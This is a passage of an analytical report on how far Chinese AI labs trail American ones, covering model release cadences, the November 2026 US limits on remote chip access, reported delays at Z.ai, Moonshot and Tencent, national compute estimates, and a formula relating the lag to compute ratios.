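| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 to 7.2 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 to 6.4 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 5 |

The lag in months is much shorter than it was in early 2024. It fell steeply that year, grew during 2025 and shrank again in the first half of 2026. Other work supports parts of this pattern. The study of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek R1 and grew afterwards. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which had come out less than three months earlier. The British cyber tests show a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025. By Raschka's count, R1 was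 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64.

The gap in points, shown in the last column of the table, has no such trend. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind in May 2024 but only three points behind, because the American frontier had hardly moved since GPT-4. The best score rose by six points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. A seven-point gap meant a lag of 14 months at the old pace and means six months at the new one. Faster American progress therefore explains much of the fall in the lag since early 2024, and Chinese labs have had to speed up just to stay the same number of points behind.

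Readers drew different conclusions from CAISI's May chart. The Decoder saw a widening gap, while CAISI wrote that the United States tended to lead by roughly eight months. They may have been looking at different measures of the gap. If the leader speeds up and the follower does the same some months later, the gap in capability grows while the gap in time stays the same.

On balance, the lag measured in months has not widened since 2023, but the evidence is too noisy to say whether the lag in points has. Better evidence would require an independent evaluator to write a large private test in advance and run every leading model from both countries on it for several years, with the same settings and budget. The evaluator would need to keep adding harder tasks, because the best models already solve nearly all of some current tests. The test would also need new questions for every round, because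 closed models such as Qwen4-Max run only on the developer's servers, and questions sent there are no longer secret.

The labs would also have to disclose when they finished each model, including those they never released. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would let them record those dates, but that promise wouldn't bind any Chinese lab. Even with those dates, the lag would need to be averaged over a year or more to be useful. One release cut the lag by three months in one week of April 2026, so one strong or weak Chinese model in 2027 will be little evidence of whether the new restrictions are working.

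## How often labs release models, and whether Chinese releases are slowing

If outside pressure is slowing Chinese labs, longer gaps between their model releases should be an early sign. Several news outlets reported in November 2026 that these gaps were growing. Whether they were right depends on how long the gaps normally are, which depends on what counts as a release.

### Flagship releases since early 2025

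Training a new base model from scratch usually takes longer and costs more than updating an old one with post-training or further pre-training. A chip shortage should therefore delay new base models more than updates.

Outsiders can often tell whether an open-weight model has a new base. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, twice as many as GLM-4.7, so Z.ai must have trained a new base for it. GLM-5.1 is about the same size as GLM-5, and Z.ai described both in a single paper. The software developer Simon Willison noted such details as the models came out, in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their flagships, so each new generation name from these companies counts as a new base in the table. This method is rough, because OpenAI could have trained a new base between GPT-5 and GPT-6 without changing the first digit.

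Most of the dates come from Willison, Epoch AI and a timeline by Lambert. The dates mark the day the public could first use a model, which for Chinese models is often some days before the lab releases the weights. The table leaves out small models and experimental versions, and its American entries stop in late October 2026.

| Lab | New base models or generations | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K3 (July 16, 2026) | K2 Thinking (November 6, 2025), K2.5 (January 27, 2026), K2.6 (April), K3.1 Pro (October 23) |
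| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-5 (February 11, 2026) | GLM-4.6 (September 30, 2025), GLM-4.7 (by February 2026), GLM-5.1 (April 7), GLM-5.2 (June 13), GLM-5.3 (August), GLM-5.4 (by November 26) |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), V4 preview (late April 2026) | R1 (January 20, 2025), new V3 (March 24), new R1 (May 28), V3.1 (August 21), V3.2 (December 1), new V4 Pro (August 12, 2026) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 29, 2025), Qwen3-Max (September 24), Qwen3.5 (February 16, 2026), Qwen3.8 Max (July), Qwen4-Max (November 16) | Qwen3 Thinking (July 25, 2025), Qwen3.6 Plus (March 31, 2026), Qwen3.7 Max (May) |
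| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025), GPT-6 (August to October 2026) | o3 (April 16, 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 13), GPT-5.2 (December 11), GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 (by July 31), GPT-6.1 (by October 23) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 22, 2025), Claude Fable 5 (June 9, 2026) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 24, 2025), Opus 4.1 (August 5), Sonnet 4.5 (September 29), Opus 4.5 (November 24), Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 4.7 (by May), Opus 4.8 (May), Opus 5 (by July 31), Fable 5.1 (September 1), Opus 5.5 (by October 23) |
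| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 18), Gemini 4 (August to October 2026) | New versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 6 and June 5, 2025) |

Sources disagree on the release dates of two Z.ai models. Lambert puts GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and Epoch AI puts it in early August, a minor difference. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) dates GLM-5.3's release to November 17, 2026. That must be wrong, because Willison had already quoted Anthropic's tests of the model by September 29.

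### Intervals on both counts

The medians below are in months, rounded to the nearest half.

| Lab | Between new bases or generations | Between all flagship releases |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 12 (one interval) | 3 |
| Z.ai | 6.5 (one interval) | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 16 (one interval) | 3 |
| Alibaba | 5 (four intervals) | 2 |
| OpenAI | 12 to 14.5 (one interval) | 2 |
| Anthropic | 12.5 (one interval) | 2 |
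| Google | 8 to 9.5 (two intervals) | 1.5 (2025 only) |

If every flagship model is counted, the labs release at similar rates, and Chinese labs are about as fast as American ones. New base models are much rarer, with typical gaps of five to 16 months. Most labs have only one such gap in the period, so their "median" is just that gap and is weak evidence of how often they usually release a new base. Alibaba's median is short partly because it maintains several sizes of model at once, and a new size or architecture needs a new base.

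How often Moonshot releases models depends on which ones count. Its major releases were six months apart: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. But according to Willison's notes, Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing K2's pre-training on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Although that's a lot of training for an update, K2.5 isn't a new base model, and without it the interval is a year. If every flagship counts, the interval is about three months. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) lists Kimi K2.7 Code as a topic in June, and counting that model would shorten the interval slightly.

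These release dates show no general slowdown before November 2026. After K2 Thinking, Moonshot's releases were two and a half to three and a half months apart, and Z.ai's gaps stayed close to two months for most of the period. DeepSeek was the exception. The gaps between its main releases grew from 63 days in early 2025 to 65, 85, 102 and then about 145 days for V4, before falling to about 110. Its slowdown began well before the latest restrictions.

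### What a fast cadence shows

A lab that releases models often may be improving quickly, or it may be splitting the same progress across more releases. Tencent said in its results statement that its Hunyuan team had released a major version every two months on average in 2026, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). The versions were a preview of Hy3 in late April, the finished Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 in late August and the finished Hy4 on November 4. Hy4 had far more training than its preview but the same number of parameters. Counting only new model sizes gives an interval of four months.

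Updates can also bring large improvements. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, but on launch day it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, scored only a point less than the new DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has more than 60 times as many parameters.

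Labs also release models to get attention. Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba all released new ones in the week or so before the Spring Festival in February 2026, and their training schedules are unlikely to have all ended then by chance. Z.ai had also listed its shares a month earlier, which gave it another reason to impress investors.

American release dates are also biased, because American labs sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The gap between Claude Opus 4 and Fable 5 includes time when Anthropic had a stronger model and chose not to release it. Chinese release dates are probably a better guide to when a lab finished a model.

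The number of releases can stay high during a shortage of chips. Global Times described an "intensive roll-out" of Chinese models in mid-November 2026, but two of its main examples, Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview and Tencent's Hy4 flash, take little compute to run because they use only 14 billion and 12 billion parameters for each token. A lab short of compute might well release more models like these while its next flagship was delayed. The yearly improvement in a lab's best model is more informative than the number of releases, and on Epoch AI's index Moonshot's best model had been improving about as fast as the American frontier.

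### The delays reported in November 2026

On November 16 the US Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips, and they took effect on November 19. Over the next ten days, reports of a slowdown named four Chinese companies. Some of these reports establish much more than others.

Reuters published the most specific report of a delay on November 26, summarised in Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Two unnamed people said Z.ai had fallen behind on GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters planned for November. One of them partly blamed American labs' tougher safeguards against distillation. One person also said the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German summary that also draws on The Information,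 Z.ai was now aiming for the end of the year. It released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap.

Moonshot is not behind schedule yet, but insiders expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. That would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. Moonshot trains its models on chips rented abroad, and The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Kimi K3. The company has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

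On Tencent's November 18 earnings call, its president, Martin Lau, warned of a delay. Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that it would affect the next version of Hunyuan. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, which mostly runs inference, but said that Tencent was withdrawing from some contracts for computing power that it had already paid for. In *小微日活3000万*, a detailed review of the call, the newsletter 卫夕指北 (2026) wrote that the market had expected Hy5 around the new year and that it would now come later. Tencent gave no date.

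Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned on November 19 that growth in cloud revenue might slow to between 30% and 45% and return to 50% or more by 2028. Revenue from AI and cloud services had grown 53% in the latest quarter. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen. Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max three days earlier and says it is training the next generation on its own chips. Slower cloud growth need not affect Qwen's release dates, as long as Alibaba gives its researchers priority access to the hardware.

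So by late November, only one of these four companies, Z.ai, had reportedly missed a planned release. Later coverage made the evidence look broader than it was. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), for example, the analyst Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research blamed the chip curbs for delays across the industry, but the article's examples were again Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai.

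### Whether the new rule caused the delays

The rule can't explain much of Z.ai's missed date. It took effect 11 days before the end of November. Pre-training a large model takes weeks, so a lab on course for a November launch would already have been doing its last post-training and safety tests. A sudden loss of rented chips could interrupt that work, and overseas data centres may have begun turning Chinese customers away before the rule required it. But the person who explained the existing delay to Reuters attributed it to the safeguards against distillation, and the rule came up as a reason for further delay.

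The size of GLM-5.5, about four times that of GLM-5, may be another cause of the delay. Z.ai evidently expected such a big model to take longer, since even the planned November release would have come nine months after GLM-5, compared with about six and a half months between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. Companies often underestimate how long this kind of project will take. Z.ai has also partly switched on a data centre with Chinese chips. If it moved some of the training there, its engineers would have had to spend time adapting their software. In that case older American controls would also have contributed to the delay, since Z.ai might have preferred Nvidia's chips if it could have bought them freely.

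The delay to ByteDance's Doubao 2.2, due in August, also began too early for the rule to have caused it.

The rule is a much better explanation for Tencent's expected delay. Hy4 had come out on November 4, so its successor was not late, and Lau was describing a change of plan. Tencent was also giving up particular contracts because of recent changes, which shows how the rule could reduce training. Lau still had a reason to stress the rule, because quarterly revenue had come in below expectations, AI spending was rising fast, and investors may forgive a delay more easily if Washington caused it.

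The forecast for Moonshot assumes the total cut-off that the insiders described, which may not happen. The rule requires a licence only when an overseas data centre provides a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power, and Moonshot will avoid a total cut-off if it finds enough capacity in Europe or China. The feared interval of 12 months is also how long Moonshot took to get from K2 to K3, its last two new base models, when it could rent chips abroad. It would lose the large update halfway through, which would be a real setback, but a year between new base models would be much like the pace at OpenAI and Anthropic.

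Reporters also write about late models and seldom about those that arrive on time. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all released flagships between October 23 and November 16. A shortage that began on November 19 would probably take months to affect release dates, because labs can finish models they have already pre-trained. The November reports are therefore better evidence of what people in the industry expect than of a slowdown that has already happened.

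### DeepSeek's long wait for V4

DeepSeek had a much longer delay before any of this. R1 made the company famous in January 2025, and V4 came out 15 months later, in late April 2026. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, from December 2024, so the gap between new base models was 16 months.

DeepSeek kept releasing models throughout. It updated V3 and R1 in the spring of 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, along with a V3.2 variant that reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. All of these reused the V3 base. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for R1 and V3.1 are therefore within about a fifth of its estimate for V3. Post-training was producing large gains at the time, so DeepSeek may have had less reason to hurry with a new base.

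Limited access to chips probably contributed to DeepSeek's delay. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 from April to July 2025, and V4 Pro is about two and a half times the size of V3, so it needed more hardware to train and run. But the same American rules applied to Moonshot and Z.ai, and both released new base models while DeepSeek was still working on V4, so chip controls alone can't explain why DeepSeek took so much longer. DeepSeek may have had fewer chips than its competitors, rented fewer abroad, or taken on a harder engineering task, and more than one of these could be true.

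Staff changes can also disrupt a lab. In early March 2026, Willison wrote that Alibaba's Qwen team had just lost several prominent members and worried that Qwen 3.5 might be its last great family of models. Alibaba still released Qwen3.6 Plus four weeks later and Qwen4-Max in November. If it had missed a release that spring, many people would probably have blamed chips, even if the departures were the cause.

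### The releases to watch in 2027

Five releases should show fairly clearly whether Chinese labs have slowed down. The second-column dates for Kimi K4, Qwen and DeepSeek V5 are the date of each lab's last major release plus its usual interval between releases.

| Next model | Expected without a slowdown | What would suggest one |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 | End of 2026 | Nothing by the end of March 2027 |
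| Hy5 | Around the new year | Nothing by the late spring of 2027 |
| Kimi K4 | January 2027 | Mid-2027 or later |
| Qwen model after Qwen4-Max, with a new base | April 2027 | Nothing by the autumn of 2027 |
| DeepSeek V5 | August 2027 | Nothing by the end of 2027 |

Kimi K4 is the most useful of these, because Moonshot depends most openly on rented overseas chips and insiders have said when they expect the effect. It's also the easiest to misread. If Moonshot releases a "K3.5" in January 2027 by extending K3's pre-training, it will have kept to its six-month schedule, since K2.5 was made the same way. If it releases only another update like K3.1 Pro, which added post-training to the old base, it will have missed the schedule, whatever the update is called. If K4 arrives on time because Moonshot found chips in Europe, that would show a gap in the rule, but we still wouldn't know how much a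 lab needs the chips.

Comparing delays across labs will reveal more about the cause of any slowdown than a single release date. If the rule is slowing Chinese labs, those that train abroad, such as Moonshot and Tencent, should fall behind those that train on Chinese hardware. If the safeguards against distillation matter more, labs that copied more from American models should have longer delays, wherever their chips are. If American labs also start taking longer between generations, the likelier explanation is that frontier models have become harder for everyone to build.

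Release dates alone won't show whether Chinese labs are slowing down, because a lab can keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model. Sun expects companies to watch how soon models trained on Chinese chips appear and how they compare with models trained on Nvidia's. The next Qwen and DeepSeek V5 will be the main tests, since Alibaba is training on its own chips and DeepSeek wants to use Huawei's. Wu said that Alibaba would have more control over how fast it updates its models once chip production expands in 2027 or 2028. If the next Qwen comes out in the spring and gains about as much on private benchmarks as Qwen4-Max did, it will be hard to argue that the rule slowed Alibaba much. An on-time model that is barely better than Qwen4-Max would be a slowdown that release dates don't show.

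## How much a shortage of compute slows a lab

The United States has about seven to nine times as much AI compute as China, and its leading labs probably have an even larger advantage over Chinese start-ups. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would be ten or eleven months behind, according to a simple calculation. Most measured lags are shorter, so either Chinese labs partly make up for the shortage in other ways or the calculation overstates how much it slows them.

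### Counting China's chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold chips worldwide with a combined rated speed equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch started from each chipmaker's sales and divided them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' research.

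That estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would bring China's total to about 1.7 million. A newer estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips ended up. It puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, a ratio of seven to one, compared with Parrack's nine to one. Neither of Epoch's figures counts the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad as China's.

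China also publishes little about its data centres. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their figures for Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because the data covered only verified systems. But only a very large error would close the gap. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice China's total including smuggled chips.

Spending doesn't suggest that the gap will close soon. Epoch expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) in AI in one quarter, which put pressure on their cash flow, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's figure isn't strictly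 comparable with the Chinese one, because Anthropic mostly rents, while the Chinese companies were buying equipment that will last for years.

### Labs, data centres and training runs

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute individual American labs use for research, training and inference. The table compares three of these labs with some of the largest single data centres. The ranges are 90% intervals.

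| Lab or site | H100-equivalents | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | December 2025 | Power capacity disclosed by the company |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | December 2025 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | December 2025 | An OpenAI memo, cloud bills, known sites |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | Autumn 2026 | Satellite images and permits |
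| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 130,000 | January 2026 | Satellite images and permits |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | August 2026 | Satellite images and disclosures |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the three. Epoch AI estimated the company's chips from its 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and got a similar answer from its reported $16 billion cloud bill. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts, because an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. For the Huawei site, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, analysts looked for working cooling towers in satellite images, estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment, and then estimated the number of chips.

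Epoch's estimates of labs' compute don't cover any Chinese lab. The most specific figure for DeepSeek comes from the leaked investor transcript, in which Liang Wenfeng reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) found that ratio reasonable for inference. At that ratio, the Huawei chips equal around 9,000 H100s, though DeepSeek has Nvidia chips as well. The 160,000 Huawei chips it plans to install in Inner Mongolia would add about 80,000 H100-equivalents if each counts for half an H100, which is roughly Epoch's rate for Huawei's newest training chip. Even that would be less than 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

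Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Outsiders usually estimate a run by multiplying the model's active parameters (those it uses for each token) by the number of training tokens and by six. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on about 35 trillion tokens, with 48 billion active parameters on average. That gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ calculations.

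Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a twentieth of Grok 4's total. Moonshot had not disclosed how much data it used, so they used LongCat's figure. They also assumed that K3 has 104 billion active parameters. An early article, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, had estimated 50 billion, which would roughly halve the result. The estimate also leaves out post-training, which would raise it. The largest American training run that outsiders know of may be much smaller than the largest that has taken place.

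### The final run and the work before it

A lab with fewer chips can finish the same training run by waiting longer. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete a run the size of K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. With 27,000 of them, it would take 90 days. In theory, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do it in about five days. Counting only the final run, even a severe shortage therefore delays a lab by weeks or months.

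The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute that a new model needs. Before that run, the lab tests architectures and data mixtures and trains small trial versions. Afterwards, it trains the model to handle longer contexts and does post-training. Experiments are harder to spread over more time than a single run, because the result of one often decides what to try next. A lab with ten times the chips can test ten ideas in the time its competitor takes to test one. The competitor can run smaller experiments, but some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one.

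Poor chips slow a lab's reinforcement learning somewhat less than its pre-training. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at a task, which separate copies of the model can do without constantly exchanging results. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in frontier training, but only three to five in inference, the kind of computing that generates these attempts. Domestic chips can therefore relieve a shortage for reinforcement learning sooner than for pre-training.

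### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's widely cited figure of $5.576 million for training V3 covers only the final run. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, DeepSeek said the run took under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It used 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

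The GPU-hour figure is plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Over that many GPU-hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion calculations a second, roughly a sixth of the H800's rated speed with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work.

DeepSeek said plainly that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. Many people nevertheless took it for the price of competing with OpenAI. A week after R1 came out in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

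DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 a great deal of reinforcement learning. It didn't publish the cost of this extra training until September 2025, when *Nature* printed the R1 paper. The training took 147,000 H800-hours on 512 chips, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent, excluding the cost of V3. DeepSeek also acknowledged using Nvidia's older A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

If the final run was a fifth of the work on V3, the whole project took about 14 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $28 million to rent. That figure still understates the hardware DeepSeek needed. SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the 50,000 Hopper chips DeepSeek reportedly had.

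Amodei argued at the time that V3 cost about what one should have expected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier, and he assumed that costs fell fourfold each year, which implied a much cheaper model by then. He found it more notable that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

DeepSeek still did impressive engineering to work around the H800's slower links between chips, a weakness the A800 shared. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and overlapped the transfers with calculation so that the chips spent less time waiting. This made up for much of the slowdown from the links, but making up for having a tenth as much hardware is harder.

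### Serving users and running agents

A lab trains a model once, but the compute it needs for inference rises with use. Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. So pre-training on 35 trillion tokens needs as many calculations as processing 105 trillion tokens for users. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. A lab with that much traffic would use as many calculations for inference every 10 to 35 days as it did for that pre-training run.

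A lab short of compute can match a rival's model and still be unable to offer it widely. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within four days of announcing Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). American labs run short too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. But American labs can serve more customers before they run short, and so can earn more. Huxiu put the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

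AI agents that work on a lab's own research compete with customers for the same chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a research agent uses 100 million tokens a day, mostly by rereading its own files and notes, DeepSeek could run 31,000 to 48,000 agents on those chips, leaving no capacity for customers. A lab with an equally good model and ten times the chips could run as many agents on a tenth of them and keep the rest for customers and experiments.

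OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch. Epoch also found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A lab with older chips may therefore be further behind in running agents than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. But nobody knows how much ten times as many agents would speed up research, since the agents also need chips for their experiments.

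### A formula for the lag

Researchers often combine chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. If a new method lets a lab reach the same result with half the calculations, its effective compute doubles. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and its algorithms improve by a factor *a*. Its effective compute then grows by *g·a* each year. A follower with equally good algorithms and 1/*r* of the compute has 1/*r* of the leader's effective compute. The leader was at that level *L* years ago, where

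(*g·a*)^*L* = *r*, so *L* = ln *r* / ln(*g·a*)

If *r* = 10, *g* = 4.5 and *a* = 3, then *L* = ln 10 / ln 13.5 = 2.303 / 2.603 = 0.885 years, or about 10.6 months.

If algorithms never improved, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 18 months behind. The leader's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so it had the follower's present amount ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years ago. The actual lag is shorter because the follower can use today's algorithms, which the leader did not have then.

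The value of *a* is the least certain input. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.8. Their range of five to 14 months gives values from 5.3 down to 1.8. Amodei guessed 4.

Newer figures for *g* vary. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch. The table keeps *a* at 3 and gives the lag in months.

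| Yearly growth of the leader's compute | Follower has a fifth | Follower has a tenth | Follower has a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 9.6 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| 4 times | 7.8 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| 5 times | 7.1 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

With fivefold growth and a tenth of the compute, the lag rises to 12.6 months if *a* is 1.8 and falls to 8.4 months if *a* is 5.3.

The lag depends on the ratio between the two labs' compute, not the difference. If one lab has a million chips and the other 100,000, and both have five times as many a year later, the difference grows from 900,000 to 4.5 million but the lag stays at 10.2 months. Export controls lengthen the lag only if they make Chinese compute grow more slowly than American compute. With *g* = 5, each doubling of the ratio adds about three months.

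The ratio may already be rising. Epoch found that Chinese companies owned a shrinking share of the world's AI compute, though this again leaves out smuggled and rented chips. If Chinese labs had to rely on Huawei alone, they would have a supplier that Epoch expects to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1% as much by 2028. A fourfold rise in the ratio would add six months to the lag.

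The table also shows that the lag in months gets longer when the leader's growth slows, even if the ratio stays the same. The follower is as strong relative to the leader as before, but slower growth takes more months to cover the same distance.

### Where the formula and the measurements disagree

Measured lags for the best Chinese models in 2026 mostly fall between about three and seven months. With *g·a* = 15, a lag of five and a half months means the leader has about 3.5 times the follower's effective compute. If Moonshot trained K3 with a twentieth of the calculations used in the largest American run, each calculation must have been worth almost six times as much as one in the American run.

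Part of the explanation may be that Grok 4 is the wrong comparison. It was the largest known training run, but other American labs may have built better models with fewer calculations. Chinese labs may also have gained from distillation, which the formula leaves out. By training on a stronger model's answers, a lab benefits from the compute another developer used to build that model.

A lab short of compute can also protect its training by cutting back elsewhere. Z.ai put 58% of its spending in the first half of 2025 into compute for research and training, a larger share than Anthropic or MiniMax, according to Epoch figures reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users that year. A Chinese lab with a twentieth of OpenAI's chips might therefore have more than a twentieth of OpenAI's training compute. It would have to serve fewer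 customers, but the formula doesn't include that as slowing.

Other omissions make the formula underestimate the follower's lag. It gives a lag of zero when both labs have the same compute, although a follower would still need time to learn what the leader had done and build its own version. H100-equivalents measure rated speed, which overstates what Huawei's chips can do in a large training run. The follower's algorithms may also improve more slowly than the leader's. If they improved by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3, the lag would grow by about 0.8 months every year, even if the ratio of compute stayed constant.

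That last possibility becomes more serious if AI agents do much of the research. More chips would then speed up improvements in algorithms, and a lab whose compute stayed a constant fraction of the leader's could fall further behind each year. Amodei's hope for a lasting American lead depends on something like this.

### Whether efficiency depends on scale

Recent research suggests that some methods help more when a lab has more compute. If all methods helped every lab equally, a lab with a tenth of the chips could make up for the shortage with methods ten times as good.

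Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still under a hundredfold after adding others from published research. They then trained language models at a range of sizes, using both the older LSTM design and the transformer, which nearly all current models use. The transformer's advantage grew with more compute. When they included gains that depend on scale, they could account for an improvement of almost 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. Many of the other innovations helped about equally across model sizes.

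In the formula, a method that works only at the leader's scale gives the follower no benefit. In the extreme case where all recent progress came from such methods, a tenfold shortage of compute would delay the follower by up to 18 months instead of 10.6. Chinese labs already train transformers at a large scale, so they have most of the benefit of the biggest gain in the study. A future method might work well only with at least ten times the compute of K3, in which case a shortage would delay them more than it does now.

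Discovering methods also takes compute, but often not very much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s. Among those that took significant resources, the requirements doubled each year. The eight-H100 estimate supports the view that a lab short of compute can keep innovating, but it doesn't account for how much each innovation helped, and some innovations, such as the transformer, help far more than others.

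Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked more directly whether a lab can make up for less research compute with more researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, a lab could easily substitute researchers for compute. In a second, which accounted for how large experiments must be to be informative about frontier models, it needed both. The second model seems closer to the problem Chinese labs face, but four companies are too few to show which is right.

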